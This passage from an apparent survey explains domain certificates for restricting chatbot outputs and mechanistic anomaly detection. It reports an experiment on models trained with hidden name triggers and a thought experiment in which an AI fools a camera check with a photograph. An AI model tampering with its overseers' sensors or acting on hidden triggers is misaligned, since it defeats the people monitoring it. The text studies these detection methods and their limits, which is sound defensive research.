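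The guarantee has an important gap, however. It limits the probability of each forbidden response separately, and there are many ways to explain tax fraud. Adding up the bounds for all forbidden responses of N tokens gives

T · 2^(kN) · G(F_N),

where G(F_N) is the total probability that G produces one of them. In the example, keeping this below one in a million would require G(F_N) to be below about 10^−36. Sampling can't confirm such a number, and low-probability estimation methods don't prove upper limits.

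Because nobody can list all forbidden responses, Emde and colleagues compute the bounds for a finite test set and define a domain certificate as the largest bound on any response in it. For a system that answers ten requests per second, they suggest aiming for a certificate of about 10^−9 if the developer can tolerate one response from the test set per year. This calculation works for a single response, but if the set contains 1,000 responses that all reach the limit, the expected number per year is 1,000 times as high.

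The experiments covered Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical system, L had 8 billion parameters and G had 184 million. In all three experiments, when the filter rejected 10% of in-domain test responses, 95% of the out-of-domain ones had a bound below 10^−10. Because of the repetitive texts in the news experiment, the researchers reported the 99.99th percentile there instead of the true maximum, so that figure doesn't certify every text in the test set.

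Stricter certificates make the system less useful. The table shows how many questions the medical system answered correctly on a standard test. An answer counts only if the filter also accepted a correct written response.

| Certificate | Correct and accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10^−5 | 66.7% |
| 10^−10 | 47.7% |

Repeated attempts can recover some rejected answers. If the filter rejects 15% of the responses to a prompt, allowing three attempts reduces refusals to about 0.3% and takes an average of 1.17 samples, but it triples the bound. The developer must also train G and run it on every response.

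Since G doesn't read the prompt, the filter can accept a response that is normal in one context and wrong in another. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer to a question about tax returns, but a tax chatbot might give it to someone who asks how often to shower. Emde and colleagues also expect G to have trouble distinguishing similar sentences with opposite meanings. The certificate keeps a chatbot on its subject, but it doesn't stop the chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice.

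### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a way to check whether a model produced an output for the usual reasons. An ordinary-looking input might contain a hidden trigger that makes the model behave differently, while the model might use its usual reasoning to answer an unusual input. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued for this approach in 2022.

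In one thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond, and a camera is the only check. During training, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. Later, the system might put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The camera image is the same, so a detector that uses only the image can't detect the change. But the explanation for the image in training no longer applies, and a mechanistic detector should flag this. This approach is attractive because people wouldn't have to anticipate the particular trick or understand everything the system does.

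In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simple versions of the idea. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, text sentiment and other subjects. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions, using names from both groups that were not in the detectors' training data.

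The researchers used several names because, with only Alice and Bob, a detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. For most subjects, adding names made detection harder.

Some detectors measured the Mahalanobis distance of the activations. Others estimated how much the answer would change if parts of the network behaved differently, which is closer to examining why the network gave that answer. The best-performing score also used unlabelled test examples to find directions in which the activations varied unusually. Its average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral but only 0.791 for Llama. On subjects other than arithmetic, average AUROCs for Llama were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

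The same score reached 0.926 for Mistral on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer. The activations must therefore contain information that the answer lacks. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the detector picked up faulty reasoning. The models had learned which names go with which behaviour, so their activations may only encode which group a name belongs to.

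Different detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same subjects, and their success closely tracked how well a flat boundary could separate the two groups of activations. Measuring effects on the answer therefore added less independent evidence than one might hope. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and better tests. In low-stakes settings, developers can collect anomalies as they occur and improve the detector, whereas a monitor meant to prevent a catastrophe has to recognise the first one.

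David Matolcsi objects that a mechanistic detector will also flag harmless novelty. A capable system in a new situation will often succeed for reasons that played no part in its training. For example, a system guarding a diamond might use a new kind of lock to stop a new kind of burglar, and the explanation of why the diamond stayed safe during training would not include that lock. If the detector flags every such case, people must either investigate constantly or forbid the system from doing anything new.

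One possible reply is to describe the reasons more broadly. "The camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there" is still true with the new lock but false with the photograph. But an even broader description, "the camera shows the diamond because light in the right pattern reaches the lens", is true in both cases and would let the photograph pass. Someone has to choose a description broad enough to allow harmless changes but narrow enough to exclude tampering, and Matolcsi's objection seems strong as long as nobody has a general method for doing so. Johnston and colleagues don't answer it in their experiments, because they count every Bob-like case as an anomaly and include no harmless new way of reaching a correct answer.
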